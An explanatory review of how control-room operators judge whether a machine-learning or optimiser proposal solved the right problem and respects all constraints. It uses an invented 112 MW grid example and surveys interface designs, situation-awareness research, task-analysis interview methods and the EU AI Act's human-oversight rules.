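# How operators can check whether a machine-learning solution fits the problem and the constraints

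## What an operator has to check before accepting a proposed solution

People in control rooms run power grids, railways and airspace, and planners do comparable work for space missions and staff rosters, usually with more time. An operator is the person who is responsible for such a system and makes the final decision on a proposed action. Software now prepares some of these decisions. A machine-learning system (a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in data) or an optimiser (a program that searches for the best action within a list of limits) produces a proposed solution, which can be a plan, a schedule, a trajectory or a control action. The operator accepts, changes or rejects it, and is responsible for the result in each case.

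*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how operators work, drawing on grid, railway and air traffic organisations. Grid engineers look for remedies largely by hand and test them in a simulator. They can change how lines connect, shift generation between power plants, limit consumption or draw on batteries. Railway dispatchers change a train's speed, route or platform, sometimes within minutes of a disruption. Air traffic supervisors decide when to split or merge sectors, the blocks of airspace that controllers manage, using information they gather from several separate platforms.

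Mussi and colleagues divide such decisions into exploration, which means assessing possible courses of action, and validation, which means testing an action against the system's objectives and constraints. A tool that proposes solutions takes over much of the exploration, and this changes the validation. Engineers who work out a remedy by hand know which forecast they started from and which limits they took into account. When a tool supplies the remedy, they have to find out both before accepting it. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), writing at the French grid company RTE, insist in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* that operators remain responsible even when an assistant takes part.

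### The problem check and the constraint check

In the problem check, the operator judges whether the system solved the problem the operator faces. The check covers the data, goal and assumptions behind the calculation. For example, a tool that minimises total train delay has solved the wrong problem if the dispatcher needs to get the last connecting train out tonight. Marot and colleagues list a related pitfall, in which an assistant misreads the user's intent and gets in the way.

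In the constraint check, the operator judges whether the proposed solution respects all operational limits, including any that the system was not given. Hard constraints may never be broken, while soft constraints are preferences that an operator may trade against other aims, such as punctuality or a lighter workload. On a power line, the hard constraint is usually thermal, because current heats the conductor and the line may not exceed its temperature rating. This limit depends on duration, since a line can often carry a current for a few minutes that it could not carry for an hour. Grid operators also follow the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. An action can therefore be harmless on the grid as it stands but unacceptable because the loss of one element would then push the grid past its limits.

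Constraints are hard to check when they are unmodelled, meaning that they are real limits missing from the system's data or formulation. Such a limit may be too recent to be in the database, or it may exist only in a phone call or a shift log. In railway operations, Mussi and colleagues expect dispatchers to judge rescheduling proposals partly on contextual information that the AI system lacks. Even N−1 is an unmodelled constraint if a tool tests only the intact grid.

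### An invented example: 112 MW on a 100 MW line

In this invented example, a grid operator sees a forecast at 15:30 that a line with a limit of 100 megawatts (MW) will carry 112 MW at 18:00. A tool proposes a switching action at a nearby substation that would move part of the flow onto parallel lines and bring the line down to 94 MW. The operator's screen shows the action, the figure of 94 MW and the word "feasible", and this display is identical in the three cases below.

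**The action is sound.** The forecast is ten minutes old and the overload is real. The substation is in service, the parallel lines have room for the extra 18 MW, and the grid could withstand the loss of any one element after the action, so the operator should accept it. This case matters as much as the faulty ones because an operator who rejects the action out of general distrust has to find at least 12 MW of relief elsewhere, for instance by paying power plants to change their output.

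**The substation is closed for maintenance.** The forecast is current, the overload is real and the arithmetic is right. With the proposed switching, the line would carry 94 MW and every limit in the tool's model would hold, but nobody can carry out the switching while a crew is working in the substation. The solution therefore passes the problem check but fails the constraint check. Rerunning the tool would not reveal the error, because the closure is in the maintenance schedule and not in the tool's data.

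**The forecast is out of date.** The tool used a forecast issued at 09:00, but the wind has since changed, and the newest forecast puts 124 MW on the line. If the switching still removes 18 MW, the line ends up at 106 MW, which is above its limit. An operator who tests the proposal against the 09:00 forecast will find nothing wrong with it. If the newest forecast were 97 MW instead, the line would not be overloaded. The same switching would take it to 79 MW and break no limit, but it would be unnecessary. The proposal would then pass the constraint check on current data and fail the problem check, so the operator needs to make both checks.

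An operator has limited time to check a proposed solution. Mussi and colleagues use the term Last Time To Decide for the latest moment at which an action must begin, which is the deadline minus the action's lead time. If the deadline is 18:00 and the switching takes ten minutes, the operator can decide on it as late as 17:50. If the fallback is a power plant that needs two hours to start, the operator must decide on the plant by 16:00. An operator who discovers the closed substation at 15:50 can still start the plant in time, but by 16:10 that option is gone, even though the switching isn't due until 17:50. The checks are therefore more useful if the operator can finish them while the fallback is still available.

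### Why an accuracy score or a "feasible" label settles neither check

Suppose the tool gave an acceptable action in 980 of 1,000 test cases, an accuracy of 98%. An operator facing a single case cannot tell from this score whether the tool's proposed action is acceptable. The average can also hide where the errors are. If 50 of the test cases involved disrupted conditions and 15 of the 20 failures were among them, the tool failed in 30% of disrupted cases, where operators most want help, and in about 0.5% of the rest. Past cases may also be a poor guide to future ones. Marot and colleagues expect familiar remedies to stop working in some situations as the move to renewable energy changes how the grid behaves, even within a single year.

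The score also depends on what the test counted as "acceptable". If the developers graded the actions with a simulator that uses the same list of limits as the tool, and that list leaves out substation closures, then an action through a closed substation counted as a success. In that case, a better score is no evidence that the tool takes closures into account.

A "feasible" label is more precise than a score, which makes it easy to misread. It means that the optimiser has found an action *x* that satisfies *g*(*x*, *d*) ≤ 0 for every limit on its list, where *d* is the data it holds. For the power line, *g* is the flow minus 100 MW. With the morning's forecast, *g* is 94 − 100 = −6, so the label is correct for that data. With the newest forecast of 124 MW, *g* is 106 − 100 = +6, which violates the limit. The operator still has to check whether the list of limits is complete (the constraint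 check) and whether the data and the goal are right (the problem check). An "optimal" label adds only that no other action scores better on the programmed goal, given the same limits and data.

Both figures help operators screen out bad proposals, but neither is enough to justify accepting a proposal. A tool with a low score deserves little of an operator's time, and an action that breaks a modelled limit needs no further study unless that limit is wrong.

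### What the operator has to know, and how checking fails

Both checks depend on what the operator knows about the state of the system. Human-factors researchers call this knowledge situation awareness and divide it into three levels. At the first level, the operator perceives the relevant facts, which here are the forecast of 112 MW, the limit of 100 MW and the positions of the breakers. At the second level, the operator combines these facts to understand that the line will overheat and that protective equipment may disconnect it. At the third level, the operator projects what will happen next, such as where the 112 MW would flow if the line were disconnected and which neighbouring line would then overload.

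In the invented example, both faulty proposals get past an operator who is missing one fact at the first level, the closure in one case and the age of the forecast in the other. Good understanding and good projection do not help, since the operator would be reasoning from outdated information about the grid. Understanding can also fail when the operator has the fact. For example, the operator may read the time of the forecast on the screen without realising that a change in the wind since 09:00 has made the proposal useless.

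Over-reliance means accepting a system's proposal when it is wrong. Marot and colleagues explain how it could arise using a distinction from psychology between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. In ordinary situations, they note, people mostly accept their intuitions with little deliberation. This habit serves experts well and takes little effort, but it can lead them to overlook unusual information. In their design, the AI assistant strengthens the intuitive side, and the operator makes the final decision through deliberate reasoning. If so, a tool that is nearly always right encourages operators to accept its proposals with just as little deliberation. They also warn that staff who rely on persuasive recommendations may gradually lose their detailed knowledge of the grid, and with it the ability to notice a bad recommendation. These arguments are based on analogy with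 earlier automation, and the size of either effect in a control room has to be measured.

A fair test of over-reliance has to include sound proposals as well as faulty ones, and count both the faulty ones that operators accept and the sound ones they reject. If it counted only the faulty proposals accepted, an operator who rejected every proposal would get a perfect score despite getting no benefit from the tool.

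### What the EU AI Act requires

According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, to monitor it for anomalies, to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output (which the Act calls automation bias), to interpret that output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to stop the system safely. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes safety components in electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028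 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I, a list of product laws. A system already on the market or in service before the relevant date comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

It is less clear whether a tool that recommends actions to a control room is high-risk. The amended Act excludes systems that serve solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or optimisation, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* fall on both sides. A system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution or grid stability counts as high-risk. A system that warns the control centre of a coming outage, so that the operator can switch loads in time,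 does not, partly because it "only enriches the decision-making options". A tool that proposes switching actions resembles both. The reasoning behind the second example is also somewhat circular from the operator's point of view, because the presence of a human who decides helps to exempt the tool from the requirement that this human be able to oversee it properly.

Even where Article 14 applies, it contains no test for whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it an open challenge to set standards for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough. It takes evidence to establish whether a particular display lets an operator carry out the two checks.

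### The kinds of evidence

Interviews and task analysis can show which facts operators believe they need. One form, goal-directed task analysis, starts from the operator's goals and decisions. Interviews and task analysis are also a good way to find unmodelled constraints, because experienced staff often know of them without having written them down. But a list of needs doesn't prove that displaying those facts improves decisions.

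Technical demonstrations show that a program can produce something useful for the checks, such as a set of alternative plans or a report of which constraints a plan breaks. They also show how long the computation takes. A demonstration without operators doesn't show whether anyone would read the report or act on it correctly.

Controlled experiments give the most direct evidence about over-reliance. The experimenters plant the faults, so they know which proposals are faulty and can count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections under each of two displays. These experiments are usually less realistic, since the task may be simplified and the participants may be students. Evaluations with working operators, such as those of GridOptions, a tool that proposes switching actions on a power grid, are closest to the real job and can show whether a tool fits the shift, the time pressure and the other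 screens. They tend to involve few people and no comparison group, and on a live grid nobody can observe what the rejected action would have done.

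## Theory: what information the checks require

In the invented grid example, the screen shows only a switching action, a figure of 94 MW and the word "feasible", so an operator cannot tell the sound proposal from the faulty ones. Some researchers suggest that an interface should show the conditions under which a system tends to fail. Others suggest showing the system's reasoning, or the evidence for and against a range of options. Most of this work consists of arguments and designs, with few measurements. Each suggestion can still be tried on the example by asking whether an operator with the extra information would notice the closed substation and the outdated forecast.

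### "Trust but Verify": failures that an operator can anticipate

*A “Trust But Verify” Design for Course of Action Displays* (St. John, Manes and Osga, 2002) objects to how most laboratory studies had treated automation failure. In those studies, an alarm missed events or sounded falsely, or the automation stopped working, and participants could not know when to pay closer attention. In practice, many failures are partly predictable. The paper gives the example of a car's collision alarm that does not account for the longer stopping distance on freshly oiled roads. The alarm may fail to sound when it should, but a driver who knows this and sees the oil can watch the distance more closely.

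Half of their design, which they call conditional trust, is about making such conditions visible. They sort the conditions into three groups:

- **Data quality** covers missing data, for instance from a broken data link, and unreliable data, for instance from a sensor in bad weather.
- **Algorithm quality** covers how good the algorithm is at its best, and two kinds of gap. Out-of-bounds conditions are circumstances that the developers did not plan for, such as using the algorithm in a new region. "Extra-algorithmic" factors are considerations left out of the algorithm, such as a pilot's experience or an order to save fuel.
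- **User quality** covers the operator's skill, workload and fatigue. A tired operator may do better with an imperfect tool than without one. St. John and colleagues leave open whether an interface should display this at all.

The outdated forecast is a data quality issue, and the closed substation is a factor the algorithm omits. An omitted factor belongs to the problem check if it is an aim, such as an order to save fuel, and to the constraint check if it is a limit, such as a closure.

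The other half of the design, qualitative verification, lets operators check a proposal at several depths. The most important information is always on the screen, so even a busy operator can check it at a glance. An operator with more time or more doubts can compare options, see how each scored on each factor, or open the underlying data. At the deepest levels, operators propose their own options for the software to evaluate, or use the software only as a calculator. On the grid, an operator might glance at the age of the forecast next to the 94 MW or, for a deeper check, rerun the calculation with the newest forecast.

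St. John and colleagues studied a naval task in which an operator chooses an aircraft to intercept an unknown aircraft entering the airspace. Interviews with four former Navy specialists produced 14 factors that matter to the choice. The designers reduced these to four for the algorithm: range, weapons, fuel and the availability of a refuelling tanker. Range also accounted for several of the other factors, because the algorithm was meant to choose an interception point that avoided off-limits airspace and enemy fire where possible. The algorithm did not consider pilot proficiency, the aircraft's condition, scheduling conflicts or logistics. Operators could record these on a "sticky note" attached to each aircraft, such as "Inexperienced pilot", which they or the next shift could read later. The notes were also meant for any factors that the interviews had missed.

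For the problem check in this task, the operator also needs to know what the ranking assumes about the mission and the intruder, which a single summary score doesn't show. The fuel entry distinguishes aircraft with enough fuel to intercept the intruder from those with enough to intercept and then escort it. An aircraft can suit one mission and not the other, so the operator has to know which one the ranking assumes. Range depends on the reach of the intruder's weapons, and if nobody has identified the intruder, the algorithm assumes a worst case, such as 100 nautical miles. If the operator has since learned that the intruder is unarmed, the ranking answers a harder problem than the real one.

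The design had reached the storyboard stage. The designers drew four layouts and rated these on seven criteria themselves. Only the layout with a table over the map received no negative ratings. They had yet to decide how to weight the four factors, add indicators for missing data, or test the displays with users. The sticky note appears beside the score without changing it, so an aircraft marked "Needed for other mission" can still rank first.

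### SAFE-AI: what the system did, why, and what it would do otherwise

*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) applies the three levels of situation awareness to the AI system's behaviour to sort the information that explanations should give.

Level 1 covers what the system did, including its inputs and outputs. An operator could ask, "Which forecast did the tool use?" If the answer is "the one issued at 09:00" and the operator knows that the wind has changed since then, the operator can tell that the forecast is outdated.

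Level 2 covers why the system did it, in terms of its goals and constraints. An operator could ask, "Which limits did the tool apply to this action?" If the answer is "the thermal limits of the lines", an operator who knows about the maintenance work can see that the calculation would not have ruled out a closed substation.

Level 3 covers what the system will do next and what it would do if something changed. An operator could ask, "What would the tool propose if this substation were unavailable?" Sanneman and Shah call this forward simulation, because the user changes an input or a constraint and sees what follows. They also describe backward reasoning, which starts from the desired result and works out what it would take. In the grid example, the switching removes 18 MW from a line with a limit of 100 MW, so it is needed only if the forecast is above 100 MW and is sufficient up to 118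 MW. An operator who sees these two limits can compare them with the newest forecast. At 112 MW the action fits, at 124 MW it is too weak and at 97 MW it is unnecessary. This assumes that the switching removes 18 MW whatever the forecast, which the tool would have to confirm.

In Sanneman and Shah's example, a rover searches another planet for water under limits on power and terrain. The engineer who monitors it might need to know the battery level (level 1), the power needed to reach the next site (level 2) and whether the battery will last for the drive and the scientific work there (level 3). A skilled engineer can sometimes work out the third from the first two, but Sanneman and Shah argue for displaying it anyway, because such calculations are often too complex to do by hand in the time available. The mission's scientist needs partly different information, so they recommend using goal-directed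 task analysis to work out what each role needs to know.

They also propose a way to test whether the operator has the information. The experimenter freezes a simulation at random moments, asks the operator questions such as those about the battery, and compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. This technique, called SAGAT, measures what operators know. Finding out whether they make better decisions requires a separate measurement.

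SAFE-AI suits the problem check because the data, goal and assumptions are facts about the system. It helps less with the constraint check. Sanneman and Shah point out that awareness of the AI's behaviour is only one part of awareness of the whole situation. An operator could know everything about the tool at all three levels and still not know that a crew is working in the substation. The operator could learn the consequences of the closure by asking the level 3 question above, but would only ask it if they already had the closure in mind.

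### Displays for the decision and explanations for later

Mica Endsley, whose three-level definition of situation awareness Sanneman and Shah adopt, distinguishes explanations from transparency based on time. According to *Explainable and Transparent AI* (Endsley, 2019), explanations often concern the past, focus on why the system did something and are separate from its output. Transparency is part of the operator's interface and works in real time. It covers what the system knows and doesn't know about the situation, what it is doing, what it will do in the near future and whether it can handle the conditions ahead. In a later talk, *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley connects explanations mainly with mental models, meaning people's understanding of how a system works.

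The distinction affects when each kind of information is useful. If the age of the forecast is on the screen at 15:30, the operator can act on it. An explanation the next morning of how the old forecast led to the wrong action comes too late for that decision, though it may teach the operator to check the forecast's age in future. *Human-AI Teaming* (US National Academies, 2022) similarly predicts that decisions under time pressure will depend mainly on real-time displays, while explanations can also help directly when there is time to study them. A mission planner with two days to review a trajectory can read a long explanation first, but a dispatcher with three minutes can't. Some researchers would go further and show the operator the situation before the recommendation, instead of explaining the recommendation afterwards.

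Machine learning strengthens the case for real-time displays. Endsley notes that developers may update such systems monthly, weekly or even daily, so an operator's training can go out of date. The National Academies also report the opposite view, that operators in demanding military settings are too overloaded to evaluate an AI system while it is running. On this view, operators should get the information in training and briefings beforehand or in reviews afterwards. That may be right for a tool's general weaknesses, which change slowly enough to teach, but it cannot be right for the age of today's forecast, which no briefing could have covered.

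Some experimental evidence supports showing operators more information. The National Academies cite an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which people decided whether to follow an intelligent agent. Adding the agent's reasoning to the display increased correct use of the agent by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding information on uncertainty increased correct use by only another 2%, but correct rejection by another 14%. These results are more informative than a measure of trust because they count both kinds of error. They also suggest that information on uncertainty is most useful for catching bad proposals. However, the committee found that studies of transparency vary widely in what they display, so it is not yet clear which items operators need most. A measure of uncertainty also reflects only what the system represents, so the tool could report complete certainty about 94 MW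 while the substation is closed.

### The validity argument: a good prediction of the wrong thing

The problem check can fail even if the data are current and the predictions are accurate. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) explains why with the concept of validity from the social sciences. A predictive algorithm is valid if it predicts what its users think it predicts. Courts, for example, want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but the data record only arrests. Because police arrest some groups more often than others for similar behaviour, a model can predict arrests accurately and crime inaccurately. Medical costs have a similar flaw as a measure of health, since a patient who receives worse care may cost less without being healthier.

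When a decision has several aims, an algorithm that pursues only one of them can perform worse on the combined aims than its test results suggest. Coston and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias. Suppose that a railway tool compares two plans after a disruption. It correctly predicts that Plan A will cause 40 minutes of train delay in total and Plan B will cause 55. Under Plan A, however, 30 passengers will miss the last connection of the night. The tool still recommends Plan A because it counts only train delay, and more accurate predictions would not fix this.

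Coston and colleagues also point out that records show what happened after people made decisions that changed the outcome. Suppose a grid company trains a model to predict evening line loading from afternoon forecasts. Whenever the forecast was 112 MW, operators intervened, and the logged loading was about 94 MW. The model may then learn to treat a forecast of 112 MW as harmless, when the line was safe only because operators acted. It would score well on past data but give dangerous advice to an operator deciding whether to act. Coston and colleagues describe methods that correct for past decisions, but these work best if the data include every factor that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and some factors, such as a phone call between control rooms, are rarely recorded.

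To expose a poor target, they suggest imagining an oracle who can answer any question about the future. The developers write down what they would ask it, compare that question with the outcomes in their data, and identify cases where the two are likely to diverge. The dispatcher might ask, "Which passengers won't get home tonight?", while the data contain only train delays. The two may agree well enough on an ordinary afternoon, but they diverge around the last connection.

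The exercise takes place before deployment and is part of a proposed set of questions that Coston and colleagues illustrate with hypothetical answers. An operator on shift has no time for it, and their aim can change from one hour to the next. The screen could still show its result in a line such as "Minimises train delay; does not count missed connections". That would give the dispatcher the information the problem check requires in this case. The result adds little to the constraint check, because even a valid prediction of line loading does not show whether the substation is open.

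### Evaluative AI: evidence for and against each option

In the approaches so far, the system recommends one action and provides information to accompany it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, questions whether the system should recommend an action at all. He argues that a recommendation can lead people to fixate on one option, and that explanations then make the problem worse by justifying it. Even an answer to "Why A and not B?" usually gives only the reasons for A and against B, but the operator may also need the reasons against A and for B.

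In Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, the software may narrow down the options, but the person chooses which of them to examine. The software then gives evidence for and against each option and explains the trade-offs between any two. In his example, a doctor is diagnosing a skin lesion, and the interface highlights three of seven possible diagnoses. If the doctor looks at basal cell carcinoma, the interface shows the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it. GridOptions applies the same idea to the power grid.

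Miller bases the argument partly on how good decision makers work. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixated on their initial idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The usual warning is that fast thinking causes over-reliance, but Miller argues that experts use intuition to find plausible options, and that a tool should help them test those options without suppressing the intuition. He adds that much of the evidence on people ignoring explanations comes from ordinary participants with little at stake, who may behave differently from experts.

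*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of the idea based on the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *e*, this is usually defined as log[*P*(*e* | *h*) / *P*(*e* | not *h*)]. The weight is positive if the evidence is more likely when the hypothesis is true, and negative if it is less likely. With this approach, participants made more accurate decisions and relied less on the system than with recommendations or with explanations alone. However, they failed to use the system when it was right slightly more often than with recommendations, a problem called under-reliance.

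For a control room, the main benefit is that alternatives are ready when a proposal fails. If the screen already shows the fallback power plant with its cost and lead time, an operator who discovers at 15:50 that the substation is closed doesn't have to start a new search. Reading the case against the switching might also prompt the operator to think of the closure, although that would need testing.

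The comparison does not reveal either fault. If the tool evaluates every option with the 09:00 forecast, all the results share the same error and can look consistent. The closure is not in the tool's data, so the evidence for the switching looks the same whether the substation is open or closed. Miller also acknowledges that his approach does not help to work out what matters to the people affected, so the operator still has to determine the goal in the problem check. He expects the approach to demand more mental effort than a recommendation, and people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes and enough time to explore, which suits a planner better than a dispatcher with trains already waiting.

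### Omissions that the designers do not know about

A display can list only the omissions its designers know about. St. John and colleagues could list pilot proficiency as a factor outside the algorithm because it had come up in their interviews. If nobody had mentioned it, it would have been missing from both the algorithm and the list of exclusions. Such a list may do harm if operators assume it is complete. This difficulty affects the constraint check most and has three main replies.

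Designers can respond by stating their assumptions. The designers of the grid tool can't know which substations will be closed next March, but they can write "Assumes that all substations are in service", which covers every future closure, planned or not. They can also state what the tool tested, such as "Line limits tested on the intact grid only". This is shorter than a list of everything it did not test, and it lets an operator notice that the N−1 test is missing. But the operator still has to connect a general statement to the particular crew in the substation, and may stop reading a sentence that appears under every proposal. Designers also can't state assumptions they don't realise they are making.

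The software could also warn operators when conditions are unusual, for instance when current inputs differ from those in its training data. This can catch some out-of-bounds conditions, such as a wind pattern that was not in the training data. It would not catch the closure, because 112 MW on a weekday evening is an ordinary input and the closure is not an input. The National Academies identify an open research need to help people understand when a system is near its limits, including when the system cannot detect this itself.

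The third response is to let operators add limits. This can cover more cases than the other two, because an operator may know of a limit that the designers never thought of. A sticky note is a weak version that serves as a reminder. A stronger version treats the operator's entry as a constraint and reruns the calculation, as in forward simulation. If the operator marks the substation as unavailable, the tool has to find another action or report that there is none.

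Entering a missing limit and rerunning the tool works only if the operator remembers the limit while looking at the proposal. The tool must also be able to represent the limit, which is simple for a closed substation but harder for a neighbouring control room's preference against an action. The rerun must finish while the fallback is still available. Entries can also go out of date. If a substation is closed for a crew that leaves at 17:00 and nobody removes the closure, the tool will start to rule out sound actions, so each entry needs an expiry time or an owner.

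Some limits, such as a hidden defect in a breaker, are unknown to both designers and operators, and no display can show them. Operators protect against these with margins and fallbacks, such as the N−1 rule, which protects the grid without anyone having to foresee why an element would fail.

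## Interviews and task analysis: finding out what operators need to know

Designers have to learn what operators need to know before they can show it on the screen. In the invented grid example, the operator didn't know that the tool's forecast dated from 09:00 or that a crew was working in the substation. Researchers usually identify such needs by interviewing experienced operators, but they can also start from the physical system and work out what any operator would have to know. Some methods are more likely than others to reveal these needs.

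### Goal-directed task analysis

Goal-directed task analysis is an interview method for identifying situation-awareness requirements, meaning the facts, interpretations and projections that an operator needs for a particular decision. The analyst asks experienced operators what they are trying to achieve and breaks each goal into subgoals. For each subgoal, the analyst lists the decisions the operator has to make, usually as questions, and asks what the operator has to know to answer them. The analyst then sorts these needs into the three levels of situation awareness. A conventional task analysis records what operators do, such as which screen they open first, but could miss what they are looking for on it.

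*Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking* (Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin, 2021) examines what pilots need to know to dock a ship at wharf 16 in the Canadian port of Trois-Rivières. Specially licensed pilots take charge of ships on this stretch of the Saint Lawrence. To enter the dock, a ship has to turn 90 degrees out of the river, and the pilots have to plan well ahead because it can take up to 30 minutes to stop. The researchers interviewed eight of these pilots, who had 13.9 years of experience on average, using a guide prepared with an expert who had more than 20 years' experience. In video calls lasting one to two hours, each pilot summarised the manoeuvre, answered questions about a recording of a docking, and corrected a draft of the analysis.

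The result was 8 main goals, 50 subgoals and decisions, and 116 requirements, of which 80 were at level 1, 26 at level 2 and 10 at level 3. For the turn into the basin, the level 1 requirements include the strength and direction of the wind and current, the ship's position and speed, and the engine power. At level 2, the pilot has to understand how far the speed is from the desired speed and how much the conditions will make the ship drift. At level 3, the pilot has to project the ship's position and speed at the turn.

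Pilots coming downstream use two different docking strategies, but the main goals and requirements were similar among all eight pilots. The same information on a display may therefore help operators check a tool's proposed solution, even if they would have chosen a different plan.

Haffaci and colleagues acknowledge that the pilots worked from memory and could report only what they could put into words. The pandemic had ruled out direct observation, so the list may lack things that pilots notice without being aware of it. The study also left out communication between the bridge and the tugboats. A similar omission in a control room would seriously weaken the constraint check, because news of a closure may arrive by phone.

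The fragment below illustrates the method with the invented grid example and does not come from interviews. The goal is to keep every line within its limits this evening, the subgoal is to relieve the line forecast to carry 112 MW at 18:00, and the decision is "Accept this switching action?"

| Level | Needed for the problem check | Needed for the constraint check |
|---|---|---|
| 1: perceive | Issue time of the forecast that the tool used; the newest forecast; the goal that the tool pursues | State of the substation and any work planned there; the limits on the tool's list; flows on the parallel lines |
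| 2: understand | Whether the action is still necessary (forecast above 100 MW) and still sufficient (forecast up to 118 MW) | Whether anyone can carry out the switching; whether the parallel lines have room for another 18 MW |
| 3: project | Flow on the line at 18:00, with and without the action | Flows after the loss of any one element; whether the fallback plant can still start in time if the switching falls through |

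The wording of the decision affects what operators say they need to know. If the analyst had interviewed operators before the tool arrived and had written the decision as "How can I relieve this line?", they would have mentioned the newest forecast and the state of the substation. They would probably not have mentioned the issue time of the tool's forecast or the limits on the tool's list, because people who work out a remedy themselves already know what they started from. An older analysis therefore needs new decisions once a tool begins to propose solutions.

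### Turning requirements into test questions

An experimenter can turn each requirement into a question with a checkable answer. In SAGAT, the experimenter freezes a simulation and questions the operator. The level 1 question might be "When was the forecast behind this proposal issued?", the level 2 question "Is the action still sufficient on the newest forecast?", and the level 3 question "Which line will be closest to its limit at 18:00 if you accept?"

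*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) describes a procedure for designing interfaces for people who direct groups of robots. Designers use the same requirements to decide what the interface shows and to write the questions for testing it with users. This is efficient, but if the analysis misses a requirement, the interface and the test will both omit it, so the test can't reveal the gap.

Questions can be quite open-ended. In *Operators' cognitive performance under extreme hot-humid exposure and its physiological-psychological mechanism* (2024), operators in an experiment simulating a nuclear plant emergency wrote down the approximate ranges of pressures and temperatures and the states of switches and valves. They also judged the condition of equipment such as the reactor, identified the accident and located the fault.

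The number of questions is a compromise. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) derived its questions from a goal-directed task analysis and asked six at each level, each with two possible answers. The researchers feared that more questions would force participants to answer from long-term memory. However, a participant who guesses every time will get three of the six right on average, and has about one chance in nine of getting at least five right. The researchers accept that this format probably made their measurements noisier.

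A simpler alternative is to ask operators how aware they were. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists self-rating after a trial among the main measures in aviation, alongside freeze-and-recall questions. One widely used self-rating is SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique. However, people can't rate their ignorance of something they have never heard of. An operator who wrongly believes that a substation is open may feel fully informed and give a high rating, while a freeze question about the substation would expose the error. Unlike freeze questions, though, a self-rating needs no simulator and no interruption, so researchers can use it after a real shift.

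Correct answers to freeze questions can also mislead, because the test depends on how well the experimenter has analysed the situation. Mulder, Borst and van Paassen, in *Designing for Situation Awareness*, give the example of a pilot who is approaching a runway slightly too high and slightly too slow. An experimenter who asks about height and speed will learn whether the pilot knows these two facts, but not whether the pilot understands that lowering the nose would correct both errors at once by exchanging height for speed. Similarly, a grid operator could recall the forecast, the limit and the tool's 94 MW perfectly without seeing that the loss of a parallel line would undo the benefit.

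### The Knowledge Audit

The Human-Machine Teaming Knowledge Audit is an interview method for systems that are still in development. It comes from the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), written for MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. The guide condenses the research literature into ten themes, such as observability (whether people can see what the automation is doing and why) and directability (whether they can redirect it).

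A full interview takes about 90 minutes. In the first 30, the interviewer describes the planned tool in enough detail for the expert to imagine using it, and asks about the expert's hardest tasks, the automation they use now and a difficult incident they have experienced. The remaining hour is for the audit questions, such as "What do you want the automation to tell you as it's working for you?" The interviewer also asks when the expert was last confused about what a system was doing, and under what conditions it tends to give unreliable information. The interviewer keeps pressing for specific occasions because experts tend to describe their work in general terms.

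The interviewer also has a list of things to listen for, which McDermott and colleagues advise against reading out. For observability, the list includes the problem the automation is solving, the constraints on that problem and the errors the automation is likely to make. These items closely match the problem check and the constraint check. In one of their examples, from interviews about a planning tool, an expert asked whether the tool's analysis of time and distance accounted for the difference between road and cross-country travel. Another audit question is what local knowledge the automation would need to be effective, which is a direct way of asking for unmodelled constraints.

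After the interviews, the analysts sort the notes by theme and write requirements from them. McDermott and colleagues set a minimum of three to five experts for each role and recommend more, so that one or two people's experience doesn't skew the results.

### MACHINA: scheduling telescopes

*Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing* (Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues, 2024) applies the Knowledge Audit to MACHINA, a system that schedules observations by a worldwide network of US Space Force telescopes. An operator enters an objective, such as keeping track of an object in a high orbit. The software breaks the objective down into requests for particular telescopes and schedules them. It optimises the schedule against a reward function, a formula that users can configure to score schedules. The researchers note that no single metric defines the best schedule in this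 field, so an operator has good reason to ask what a given schedule is optimised for.

The interviewees came from three groups. User-developers test new features on telescopes in Hawaii, Colorado and elsewhere. A detachment of the 18th Space Defense Squadron watches for threats to US and allied satellites. Operators of GEODSS, an existing telescope network, monitor objects in deep space. The paper is inconsistent about how many people were interviewed. Its text implies eight (three user-developers, four squadron members and one GEODSS operator), but its participant table lists seven, with only three from the squadron. The sessions it describes also total seven people, with three interviewed individually and four squadron members interviewed as a group. On either count, there was only one GEODSS operator, which is below the minimum McDermott and colleagues recommend.

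Each interview lasted 60 minutes, with one researcher leading and two taking notes and asking follow-up questions. The researchers asked about the interviewee's mission and main difficulties, introduced MACHINA, asked about a situation that had required improvisation, and then went through the audit questions. At least two researchers separately searched the notes of each interview for requirements. They found 22, of which the paper presents seven.

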